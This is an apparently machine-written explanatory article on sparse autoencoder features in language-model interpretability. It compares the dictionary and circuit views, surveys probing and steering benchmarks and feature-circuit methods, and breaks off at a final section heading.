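# Sparse autoencoder features as a dictionary and as parts of circuits: what each view can establish

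## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what do the two views say about it?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes a long list of numbers that people can't interpret and rewrites it as a short list of active "features", many of which people can name, such as Korean text or words beginning with S. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a trained network computes its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that field, traces the idea to earlier work on sparse coding. In the 1990s researchers broke natural images into sparse combinations of basic patterns and found a surprising match between these patterns and cells in the visual cortex.

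Researchers differ over what a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature is. Some treat it as an entry in a dictionary, with a meaning that can be recorded and looked up. Others treat it as a step in a computation. Both views raise the question of whether the model uses these features or whether they exist only because someone trained an SAE.

### The numbers an SAE works on

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Attention layers move information between positions, while multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) put it in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Leaving out a rescaling step called normalisation,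 the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has made its addition. So the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Because the contributions simply add up, it makes sense to ask which component supplied which part.

A standard MLP layer computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each entry of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ is a neuron. "Activation" can mean the numbers a network computes internally for a given input, or how strongly a single neuron or feature is on.

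Neurons were the obvious units to study, but most of them proved hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they seem to be the norm. According to the LessWrong essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, and these captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or under 2%.

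The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A 500-dimensional space has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are almost at right angles. Using these directions causes interference, which means that when one concept is active, concepts with overlapping directions look slightly active too. If each concept is rare, few are active at once on any given input, and a nonlinearity can filter out the small false signals.

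In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were often active, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, the networks began to store more of them, along overlapping directions.

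*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three features are represented by arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart. If only the first feature is on, with strength 2, measuring the resulting vector along the three arrows gives 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which recovers all three strengths exactly, even though the plane has only two dimensions. If all three features are on equally, the arrows cancel to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this from a case where no feature is on.

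Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models, and neurons can be polysemantic without it. But the hypothesis led researchers to look for tools that find more directions than the space has dimensions.

### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

Given an activation vector $x$, an SAE computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b), \qquad x' = W_{dec}\,z + b'$$

The vector $z$ usually has many more entries than $x$, and nearly all of its entries are zero for any one token. Each entry corresponds to one feature. A row of $W_{enc}$ and an entry of $b$ determine when the feature is active, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction of $x$. The full set of features is the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of activity from an MLP layer with 512 neurons, and did most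 of their detailed analysis on a dictionary with 4,096 features.

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$L = \|x - x'\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The squared error makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second term, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher picks, makes the activations sparse. Researchers would prefer to penalise the number of active features, whose average per token they report as L0. But that number stays the same when an activation changes slightly, so it gives training no useful gradient, and researchers penalise the sum of the activations instead. The SAE could reduce this sum without making the activations sparser, by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers typically prevent this by holding each column at length 1.

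The three arrows from before can serve as a small dictionary: $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. Suppose the encoder measures along the same arrows, with both biases at zero and $\lambda = 0.1$. For the activation $x = (1.9, 0.2)$, the three measurements are 1.9, −0.78 and −1.12. Only the first feature remains after ReLU, so $z = (1.9, 0, 0)$ and the SAE's reconstruction is $x' = (1.9, 0)$, which omits the 0.2 in the second coordinate. The squared error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.19, for a loss of 0.23.

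Lowering the first activation from 1.9 to 1.85 raises the squared error to 0.0425 but reduces the penalty to 0.185, so the total drops to 0.2275. Minimizing this loss therefore makes the SAE underestimate how strong a feature is, an effect known as shrinkage. Later designs avoid it. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and passes any value above it through unchanged. A Top-k SAE keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, which makes the penalty unnecessary.

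The same three arrows also show why the sparsity penalty matters. Because the arrows sum to zero, the activations (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1) reconstruct exactly the same point and have the same reconstruction error. The penalty is lower for the first, whose entries sum to 3 rather than 6. However, the loss does not measure whether the model itself treats that point as two units of the first feature and one of the second.

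The simple encoder above would not find (2, 1, 0) either. It computes 1.5, 0 and −1.5 and reports only the first feature. A slower algorithm that searches for the best combination of features for each activation would do better. Bricken and colleagues tried several such algorithms but chose the weaker encoder, partly because it can handle very large datasets. They were also concerned that a stronger method might recover features that the model cannot read out of its own activations. An SAE encoder has much the same form as an MLP layer, so it should have similar power.

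### Two positions on what a feature is

On the dictionary view, a feature is a direction with a stable meaning. Once researchers have recorded that meaning, anyone who finds the feature active in any text can look it up. This view draws on Bricken and colleagues, who write an activation as a bias plus a weighted sum of feature directions. They set three conditions for a useful decomposition: people can interpret when each feature is active, they can interpret its effects on later computation in a way that agrees with the first interpretation, and the features together account for a significant part of what the layer does. With such a decomposition, researchers could monitor a network for a particular feature, or change the network's behaviour predictably by turning a feature up or down.

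The founding paper left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. It treated the appearance of similar features in different models as some evidence for the first view. People who speak of "the features of the model" as an established list are claiming more than the paper did.

The circuit view defines a feature by its role in the model's computation, meaning what influences it and what it affects in turn. A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them. In *Circuit Tracing*, also from Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe features as interpretable building blocks that a model uses in its computations. They take these features from transcoders, which are related to SAEs but imitate an MLP layer's computation. To label a feature, they look at the texts that activate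 it, the output words it promotes and the other features it connects to.

An example from Ameisen and colleagues shows how the two views differ. They gave a small model the name of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. A dictionary would list them as three entries. On this prompt, though, only the word's first letter mattered, and all three features contributed to the same later features, so the researchers grouped them as a single unit.

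A criticism of SAEs motivates the turn to circuits. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out that a dictionary decomposes the activations entering and leaving a mechanism but does not describe the mechanism itself. They argue that an account of a component's role should preferably cover both what causes it to activate and what happens afterwards. In a joint report by several laboratories, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath likewise distinguish decomposing representations from decomposing computations, and treat the second as building on the first.

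The two views overlap a good deal. The conditions that Bricken and colleagues set already include downstream effects, and nobody can draw a circuit without a list of units to put in it. The views disagree when a feature's meaning and its role do not match, as happened with the three "Digital" features. The disagreement extends to terminology. Sharkey and colleagues call the learned units "latents" because "feature" already has too many senses, while Ameisen and colleagues keep "feature" because they think it better describes the units' role in computation. The cautious usage is to call the learned unit a "feature" and leave open whether the model uses it.

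### What changes from prompt to prompt

Features are fixed after training in both the dictionary view and the circuit view, because prompts don't alter the encoder and decoder weights. A prompt changes which features are active and how strongly, and therefore how much they influence each other.

In Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, the influence of one feature on another is the source feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. If the weight is 0.5 and the source has activation 2 on a prompt, it adds 1 to the target's input. On a prompt where the source is off, it adds nothing, although both features and the direct connection between them are unchanged. Some influence also travels through attention layers, and that part depends on which positions the model attends to in the prompt.

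A circuit traced on one prompt is therefore a record of a single run, which Lindsey and colleagues call an execution trace. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

### Five claims about one feature

Suppose an SAE has a feature labelled "Korean text". Someone who cites this feature as a finding about the model could be making any of five claims, and evidence for one may give little support to the next.

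1. It fires on recognisable inputs. Researchers usually check this by collecting the texts that activate the feature most and looking for what they share. This is weak evidence by itself, since Sharkey and colleagues warn that the same procedure often yields plausible explanations for arbitrarily chosen directions.

2. It helps to rebuild activations. Delete the feature from the dictionary and the reconstruction of Korean passages gets worse. The result concerns the activations as data, and a quite different dictionary might rebuild them just as well.

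3. Changing it changes the output. Here researchers intervene by switching the feature off or turning it up. Barez and colleagues divide the test into three: whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's responses (necessity), whether activating it alone produces the concept (sufficiency), and whether the effect is confined to that concept (specificity).

4. The model's own computation runs through it. When the model reads a Korean question and replies in Korean with nobody interfering, this unit carries the information from the layers that detect the script to the layers that choose the reply. Turning a feature up cannot settle this, because later layers will react to a vector that someone adds to the residual stream whether or not the model would ever have written it there. Better evidence is an account that correctly predicts the results of interventions it was not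 fitted to, a standard that Shi and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness.

5. Any adequate method would find it. This is the claim that a feature basis exists, a set of units that the model itself computes with, possibly more of them than the space has dimensions. Barez and colleagues state a mathematical version: if some true dictionary plus noise generates the activations, training should recover that dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its entries.

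The claims are ordered by how much they assert, but the later ones do not strictly imply the earlier ones. For example, a model could use a unit in its computation that people have no word for, which would make the fourth claim true and the first false. Shi and colleagues use a similar six-level scale and give the same warning about it. They also rank recovering the right directions below causal use, because knowing a direction is not enough to know how the network uses it.

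The two views depend on different claims in this list. A catalogue that researchers can compile once and consult anywhere needs the fifth claim or something close to it, because if another equally good method would list different units, the entries reflect the method as well as the model. A circuit account needs only units that the computation uses on the prompts under study, and it could still hold if a second set of units described the same steps equally well.

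Feature splitting and feature absorption, which both occur in trained SAEs, make the view of features as a catalogue harder to defend. In feature splitting, several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one broad feature in a small dictionary. For example, a single "bank" feature is replaced by one for investment banks and one for river banks. In feature absorption, a narrow feature activates instead of a broader one in cases the broader one should cover, which leaves gaps in the broader feature's coverage.

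Researchers still debate whether splitting is a fault, since the narrower features may just be more precise. Absorption is more clearly a fault. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a "starts with S" feature stays off for the word "short" because a feature specific to "short" is active instead, and that feature's direction already contains part of the broader one. Training encourages this because the sparsity penalty is lower when one feature is active than when two are. Anyone who relied on the "starts with S" label would wrongly conclude that "short" does not start with S.

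## What does a catalogue of features establish?

Labels like "starts with S" come mostly from looking at where a feature fires, so it is easy to miss a word such as "short" on which it fails to fire. A catalogue entry starts from the passages in a large body of text that activate the feature most. Ameisen and colleagues also show passages that activate it less strongly, down to zero, because features are often less specific when they fire weakly.

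Another part of the entry is a list of the output words that the feature promotes. The last step of a language model compares the residual stream with a vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in its vocabulary, and the dot product is that token's score. A feature with activation $z_i$ adds $z_i d_i$ to the stream, where $d_i$ is its decoder column. Leaving out normalisation again, its direct contribution to the token's score is

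$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot u_t)$$

Sorting the vocabulary by this number shows which tokens the feature promotes and which it suppresses. The list is usually more informative for features in late layers, because much of an earlier feature's effect on the output passes through the layers in between, which the formula ignores.

Large dictionaries have too many features for people to label by hand, so a second language model writes most labels. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describe the standard method in a post from March 2025. The labelling model reads passages where the feature fires most strongly, some from each band of lower activation, and some where the feature is off, then writes a short explanation. To score the explanation, a model estimates the feature's peak activation in each new passage. The score is the Spearman correlation between the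 estimates and the true values, which compares only their order. If the true levels in four passages are 0, 2, 5 and 9 and the model estimates 1, 0, 6 and 8, it has swapped the order of the first two and scores 0.8.

A dictionary can be bad even if its features have a high average interpretability score. If 9,000 of 10,000 features each fired on one particular two-word phrase, and the other 1,000 fired constantly and made no sense, the average would be about 0.9, yet almost every feature active on an ordinary sentence would be uninterpretable. Smith and colleagues therefore weight each feature's score by how often it fires. They found that two popular SAE designs do learn features that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens and often seem to have no clear meaning.

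The remaining check is a steering test. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out a common procedure that they take from Anthropic. They run the SAE on an activation $x$, store the reconstruction error, set the chosen feature to a fixed value $\alpha$, decode, and add the error back. Everything except the chosen feature cancels, so the model carries on with

$$x_{new} = x + (\alpha - z_i)\,d_i$$

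For the earlier activation (1.9, 0.2), clamping the second of the three arrows to 4 gives (−0.1, 3.68). A person or a judge model then checks whether the output has shifted towards the labelled concept. When Jørgensen and Hansen clamped a feature labelled "alcohol" and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered "Bonsoir" and then warned about excessive drinking.

Two Anthropic papers made this kind of catalogue popular. In a single-layer model, Bricken and colleagues (2023) found features with short descriptions, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Anthropic used the best-known result of that work, a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction, to make a chatbot bring the bridge into every response (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025, *Position*).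 These results were evidence that some features fire on recognisable inputs and that changing them changes the output. It was less clear whether a catalogue let anyone do something that simpler tools could not.

### Comparisons with simpler tools

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE features help to detect concepts. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. The usual tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations whose weights researchers fit to labelled examples. The SAE version fits weights to a small set of features, typically the 16 or 128 whose average activation differs most between the two classes. The team hoped that a probe built from meaningful features would be less prone to fit chance patterns in the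 data, and so would do well when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

Anyone who trains many SAE probes and reports the one that does best on the test set will find some wins by luck. To avoid this, the team imagined a practitioner who picks whichever of five ordinary methods does best on validation data, then measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved results on separate test data. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no meaningful gain with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up only 5% of the data. Validation data is a poor guide to test performance when training data is mislabelled or test texts differ from the training texts, so for these cases the team compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression.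 The SAE probe did no better on the mislabelled data and often did worse on the unfamiliar texts.

For example, one feature scored an AUC of 0.99 at spotting the phrase "living room" in English. (AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On French translations its AUC was 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. The automated label, "mentions of living rooms", was right about the English passages but did not indicate that the feature misses the French phrase.

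An earlier Anthropic study reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of tasks that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%. In a LessWrong post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, members of the team wrote that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they had tried hard to find a strong baseline.

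*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering on two layers in each of two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. The 500 concepts for each layer came from published labels of SAE features. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, including difficult negatives that used a related word in another sense. For steering, a judge model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

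| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a light form of fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature that carries the label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that detects best in training | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Each concept was originally the label of one feature, so the fifth row partly tests the labels. When the team ignored the label and searched the dictionary for the feature that best separated the training texts, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So in many cases another feature fitted the label much better than the one that carried it. The task was not very demanding, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels for the SAEs' poor results, and say that automated labels are biased towards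 single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

A direction that detects a concept well may not make the model express it. The features that were better at detecting concepts were not better at steering the model. The linear probe is an even clearer case, since it had nearly the best detection score but a lower steering score than the SAE features.

Smith and colleagues studied one task with a clear use in safety, detecting when a user wants something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some of which included jailbreaks (text meant to get round a model's refusals) that had not appeared in training. The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on these unfamiliar prompts, although the team had expected a probe built on a few features to do best there. The best single feature did worse, even after the team had fine-tuned the SAE on chat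 data. Probes with five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but transferred less well to unfamiliar ones. Partly because of this result, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

Researchers disagree about what such a result implies for the dictionary itself. In the discussion under the post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect decomposition into understandable features might give probes that generalise no better than ordinary ones. On this reading, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, which is a separate question from whether the decomposition is good. Another commenter suggested that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the benchmark's, so a probe fitted to the benchmark's labels could beat a feature that captured exactly what the model uses. Smith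 and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent or has one that the SAE failed to learn.

These objections seem right about the fourth and fifth claims, because the model may still use a feature that performs worse than a probe. They help less when someone wants to look up "harmful intent" in a catalogue and rely on the entry. The entry then has to match the human concept, and on this task it didn't match well enough.

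### Finding a concept nobody had named

Peng and colleagues defend SAEs by separating tasks where the researcher supplies a concept from tasks where the concept is the answer. Detecting whether a text mentions dogs and steering a model to talk about a bridge are tasks of the first kind. Someone who wants to know what makes readers click on a headline has no concept to supply, and so no labelled examples for training a probe. An SAE gives them thousands of candidate concepts to compare with the clicks. The answer may well be a familiar idea such as surprise, which was "unknown" only in the sense that the researcher could not have picked it out beforehand.

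They also offer reasons why SAEs did worse. Models trained to follow instructions should respond well to a prompt. For detection, an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, and Smith and colleagues found that a probe trained on the reconstruction did slightly worse than one trained on the activation.

The DeepMind team's one success with SAEs fits this account. Among the features that best separated harmful from harmless training prompts, they noticed one for question marks and realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They cleaned up the data before the final comparison, so the SAE had indirectly helped the linear probe that beat it. Kantamneni and colleagues made a similar discovery in a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing. A feature that fires mainly on punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often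 ended in a full stop.

However, they could have learned the same thing from an ordinary probe. When they ran one over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation. An SAE may still have an advantage, since it splits a difference between two datasets into many candidate explanations while a probe gives a single direction. But the 2025 comparisons don't measure how much this helps.

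Discoveries like these are mostly about data. They can be checked by counting the question marks in two sets of prompts, or by testing whether surprising headlines get more clicks, without settling what a language model uses internally. Smith and colleagues point out that an SAE trained on one model can help find faults in data meant for another. Success at making such discoveries therefore supports the claim that features fire on recognisable inputs, but adds little support for the claims about the model's computation.

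Results from 2026 are mixed. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that AxBench had understated how well SAEs perform, and replaced the automated labels with tags that users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, had put on their own posts. They measured the share of each post's tokens on which a feature fired, matched features to the tags whose posts they picked out best, and kept the top 50 pairs. On several of the sites, steering with these features came close to AxBench's LoRA score, though prompting still scored higher. The selection also included a step that estimates a feature's effect on the output, but dropping it made little difference, so features chosen only for where they fire could often steer as well.

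Selection explains part of the improvement. The method picks a few dozen of the clearest matches from about 131,000 features, while AxBench sampled its concepts from the published labels. The result therefore shows that some entries in a catalogue are good enough to steer with, but not that the typical entry is. Jørgensen and Hansen also could not get good steering from the SAEs they tried on another model, Llama 3.1 8B.

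*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data with known true features. Three of the four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of those features. Real activations may differ from the artificial ones, but the experiment shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of the features that generated them.

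### A label that passes the usual checks

Labels for ordinary language are hard to verify because nobody can list every text about harm or every mention of Italy, but small arithmetic problems can all be listed. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds two numbers between 0 and 99. There are only 10,000 such sums, so they could plot exactly where each feature fires on a 100-by-100 grid. The features came from a transcoder, but the researchers label transcoder features the same way as SAE features.

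One feature fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. When the researchers had only dataset examples, they mistakenly thought it meant "the sum ends in 5".

The mistake is natural, since every problem that activates the feature has a sum ending in 5. The problems where the feature stays off reveal it. Of the 10,000 problems, 1,000 have a sum ending in 5, and at most 200 of those pair a 6 with a 9. A true "sum ends in 5" feature would also fire on 41 + 54 and 37 + 28. This feature stays off for those problems, so they never appear among its top activating examples.

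The rest of a catalogue entry would probably not have exposed the error. The feature directly promotes outputs ending in 5, so the list of promoted tokens fits the wrong label too. A steering test that only looked for more answers ending in 5 might well have supported that label. Automated scoring would help only if the passages where the feature is off included other sums ending in 5, which random passages of ordinary text rarely do. The complete grid showed that the label was wrong, and no such grid exists for a concept like refusal.

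The two labels also imply different accounts of the computation. The feature detects only a pair of inputs, and separate, later features represent the last digit of the answer. If the feature meant "the sum ends in 5", the model would already have computed that digit at this point.

For ordinary text, some labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out Italian items with an AUC of 0.989, although its automated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Others are too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but found none. Several features could be labelled "say 'during'", but each covers only some of the cases, and the features seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew. The researchers had started from automated labels for some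 features and found human labels more reliable, but they still call their own interpretations typically much too coarse to match when a feature fires.

### Why steering does not show use

Of the five claims about a feature, a catalogue best supports the first, that it fires on recognisable inputs, provided the label is not taken as a complete description. The second is supported almost automatically, because training rewards features that help rebuild activations. Steering tests bear on the third, and their results are low on average in AxBench but better for selected features, which suggests that entries vary a great deal. No single catalogue can establish the fifth claim, since it concerns what other methods would find.

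A striking steering result doesn't establish the fourth claim, that the model's own computation runs through the feature, although this is the claim people most often infer from one. Any direction added to the activations can affect later layers. Wu and colleagues steered with the difference between the average activations on texts with and without a concept, and this worked better than steering with SAE features, but few people would conclude that the model computes with that difference as a unit.

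Suppose a later layer detects talk of alcohol by measuring activations along (1, 0), while the SAE has learned the direction (0.6, 0.8). Adding 10 units of the SAE's direction raises the layer's measurement by 6, which may be enough to produce a warning about drinking. The test succeeds because the two directions overlap, even though the layer measures along a different direction from the SAE's.

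Steering also creates conditions that the model would not produce by itself. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp a feature on every token, including the marker at the start of the text, and describe this as a form of controlled damage. Wu and colleagues found that, with every method they used, stronger steering made models steadily worse at following instructions. A model presumably doesn't use an alcohol feature to answer a question about French greetings, so the warning about drinking is little evidence of how it normally answers.

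Switching a feature off where it fires naturally is a fairer test, since it removes something the SAE detected in the model's own activation. This sets $\alpha$ to zero in the clamping formula, so the change is no larger than the feature's original contribution. If switching the feature off stops the model from warning about drinking when someone asks about whisky, that part of the activation mattered for the answer. Overlap between directions can still mislead, because removing 10 units along (0.6, 0.8) also lowers the measurement along (1, 0) by 6. The output alone also doesn't show which later units used the information, so researchers have to measure how one feature affects another while the model processes an ordinary input.

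## Can causal paths be traced between features inside the original model?

One way to measure how features affect each other in the original model is to change one feature at a time and record what happens downstream. But SAEs on every layer of even a small model can have hundreds of thousands of features, and each would need its own run. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) estimates all of these effects together from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as a feature's activation changes slightly.

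### From features to a circuit

The method first writes the features into the model's own computation. Wherever they have an SAE, Marks and colleagues rewrite the activation $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i z_i d_i + b' + \varepsilon$$

where the error term $\varepsilon$ is the SAE's reconstruction error, added back as in the steering test so that the model's output stays the same. But every $z_i$ is now a node in the computation that researchers can change or differentiate, and so is every error term.

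Next they choose a number $m$ that captures the behaviour. For subject-verb agreement, they take pairs of texts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and let $m$ be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a node $a$ is the change in $m$ when the model reads "The teacher" but $a$ takes the value it has on "The teachers". The gradient gives an estimate:

$$\widehat{IE} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{patch} - a_{clean})$$

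Here $a_{clean}$ is the node's value on the first text and $a_{patch}$ its value on the second. Two forward runs and one backward run give this estimate for every node. If there is no second text, $a_{patch}$ is set to zero, and the score is the negative of the activation times the gradient.

The estimate fails when the slope at the starting point is far from the average slope between the two values. Suppose $m = \text{ReLU}(a - 1)$ and $a$ goes from 0 to 4. The true effect is 3, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Integrated gradients, a slower method, averages the slope at ten evenly spaced points between the two values. Here the slope is 1 at eight of the ten points, so the estimate is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. When Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact interventions on 30 inputs, the single gradient was mostly accurate but underestimated effects in the first MLP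 layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients did much better there, so Marks and colleagues used that method for the main experiments.

An edge from an earlier node $u$ to a later node $v$ gets a score of the same kind:

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\cdot\frac{\partial v}{\partial u}\cdot(u_{patch} - u_{clean})$$

If $u$ falls by 2, $v$ changes by 0.5 for each unit of $u$, and $m$ changes by 0.4 for each unit of $v$, the edge from $u$ to $v$ scores $-2 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = -0.4$. The slope of $v$ with respect to $u$ is computed with every node between them held fixed, so that an effect travelling from $u$ through a third feature to $v$ doesn't count towards the direct edge.

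Finally, researchers average the scores over the dataset and discard nodes and edges that fall below a threshold they choose. A lower threshold gives a circuit that accounts for more of the behaviour but is harder to read.

### How much of the behaviour a circuit covers

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of subject-verb agreement in two open models, the tiny Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. To measure faithfulness, they set every node outside the circuit $C$ to its average value over the dataset and compute

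$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node set to its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's average preference for the right verb. Completeness uses the same formula for everything except the circuit, so a good circuit scores close to 0.

About 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma accounted for most of the behaviour. With neurons, accounting for just half of it took around 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. Removing only a few of the circuit's features eliminated the models' performance on the task.

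These results come from an evaluation that left out the first third of each circuit, because early features respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words. Some of the nodes are error terms, which are whole vectors that nobody can interpret, and removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the models. The comparison with neurons also depends on what counts as a neuron. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the earlier baseline used the outputs of MLP layers. When they reran the benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B with the values inside the layer, just after the nonlinearity, and a better attribution method, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores.

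Circuits small enough to read explain much less of a model's behavior. For sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees has", the team studied a Pythia circuit with 86 nodes and a Gemma circuit with 223, each with a faithfulness of 0.21. In both circuits, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote the matching verb form. Others detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. Over 85% of the features also appear in the circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars have", which suggests the models handle the two structures in much the same way.

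The faithfulness test removes nodes but keeps all connections between the remaining ones, so it supports the list of features more than the edges between them. A more direct test of an edge is to remove the earlier feature and check whether the later one still fires. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) did this in Gemma-1 2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, using prompts like "hot → cold, big → small, fast →". They found features that detect which task the finished examples illustrate, and others that carry out the task and fire on the last arrow, just before the model answers. Disabling the detection features also disabled the features that carry out the task.

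This is good evidence of a causal path between features. However, the original method did not work on these prompts until the team grouped tokens by their role in the pattern and scored all the example pairs after the first, rather than only the last.

### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used circuits to repair a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses by their biographies. Its training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so it could get every example right by detecting gender, and no label in the data could correct this.

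The team computed the classifier's circuit and interpreted each feature by hand. They judged 55 of 67 features in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma to be irrelevant to profession. One irrelevant feature fires on female-related words in biographies of women and promotes words like "husband". They set the irrelevant features to zero and then, as an optional step, retrained the classifier's final layer on the same biased data. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% means the classifier no longer tracks gender.

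| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| Removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect. A simpler baseline, which classifies biographies by their similarity to 20 keywords such as "hospital" and "university", reached 83.3% on Pythia and 90.2% on Gemma. On Gemma, that beats feature removal without retraining, but someone has to supply the keywords.

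This is stronger evidence than a steering test, because removing features that fire naturally had the effect expected from their labels. But the team didn't use the edges between features. They scored each feature by its effect on the output, read its label and decided whether to keep it. So the experiment shows that a catalogue is useful once researchers have narrowed it to features that affect the behaviour, but it provides little evidence about the paths between them.

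Two later benchmarks, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) and *SAEBench* (2025), turn the experiment into an automatic test of SAE quality. They score how much of the gap between the biased classifier and one trained on the right labels closes when features are removed. By that measure, removal without retraining closed 86% of the gap for Pythia but only 30% for Gemma. The benchmarks can select features using a probe trained to detect the unwanted cue instead of a human judge. This requires labels for the cue, which the original experiment did not need.

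### Why an edge holds only for the inputs studied

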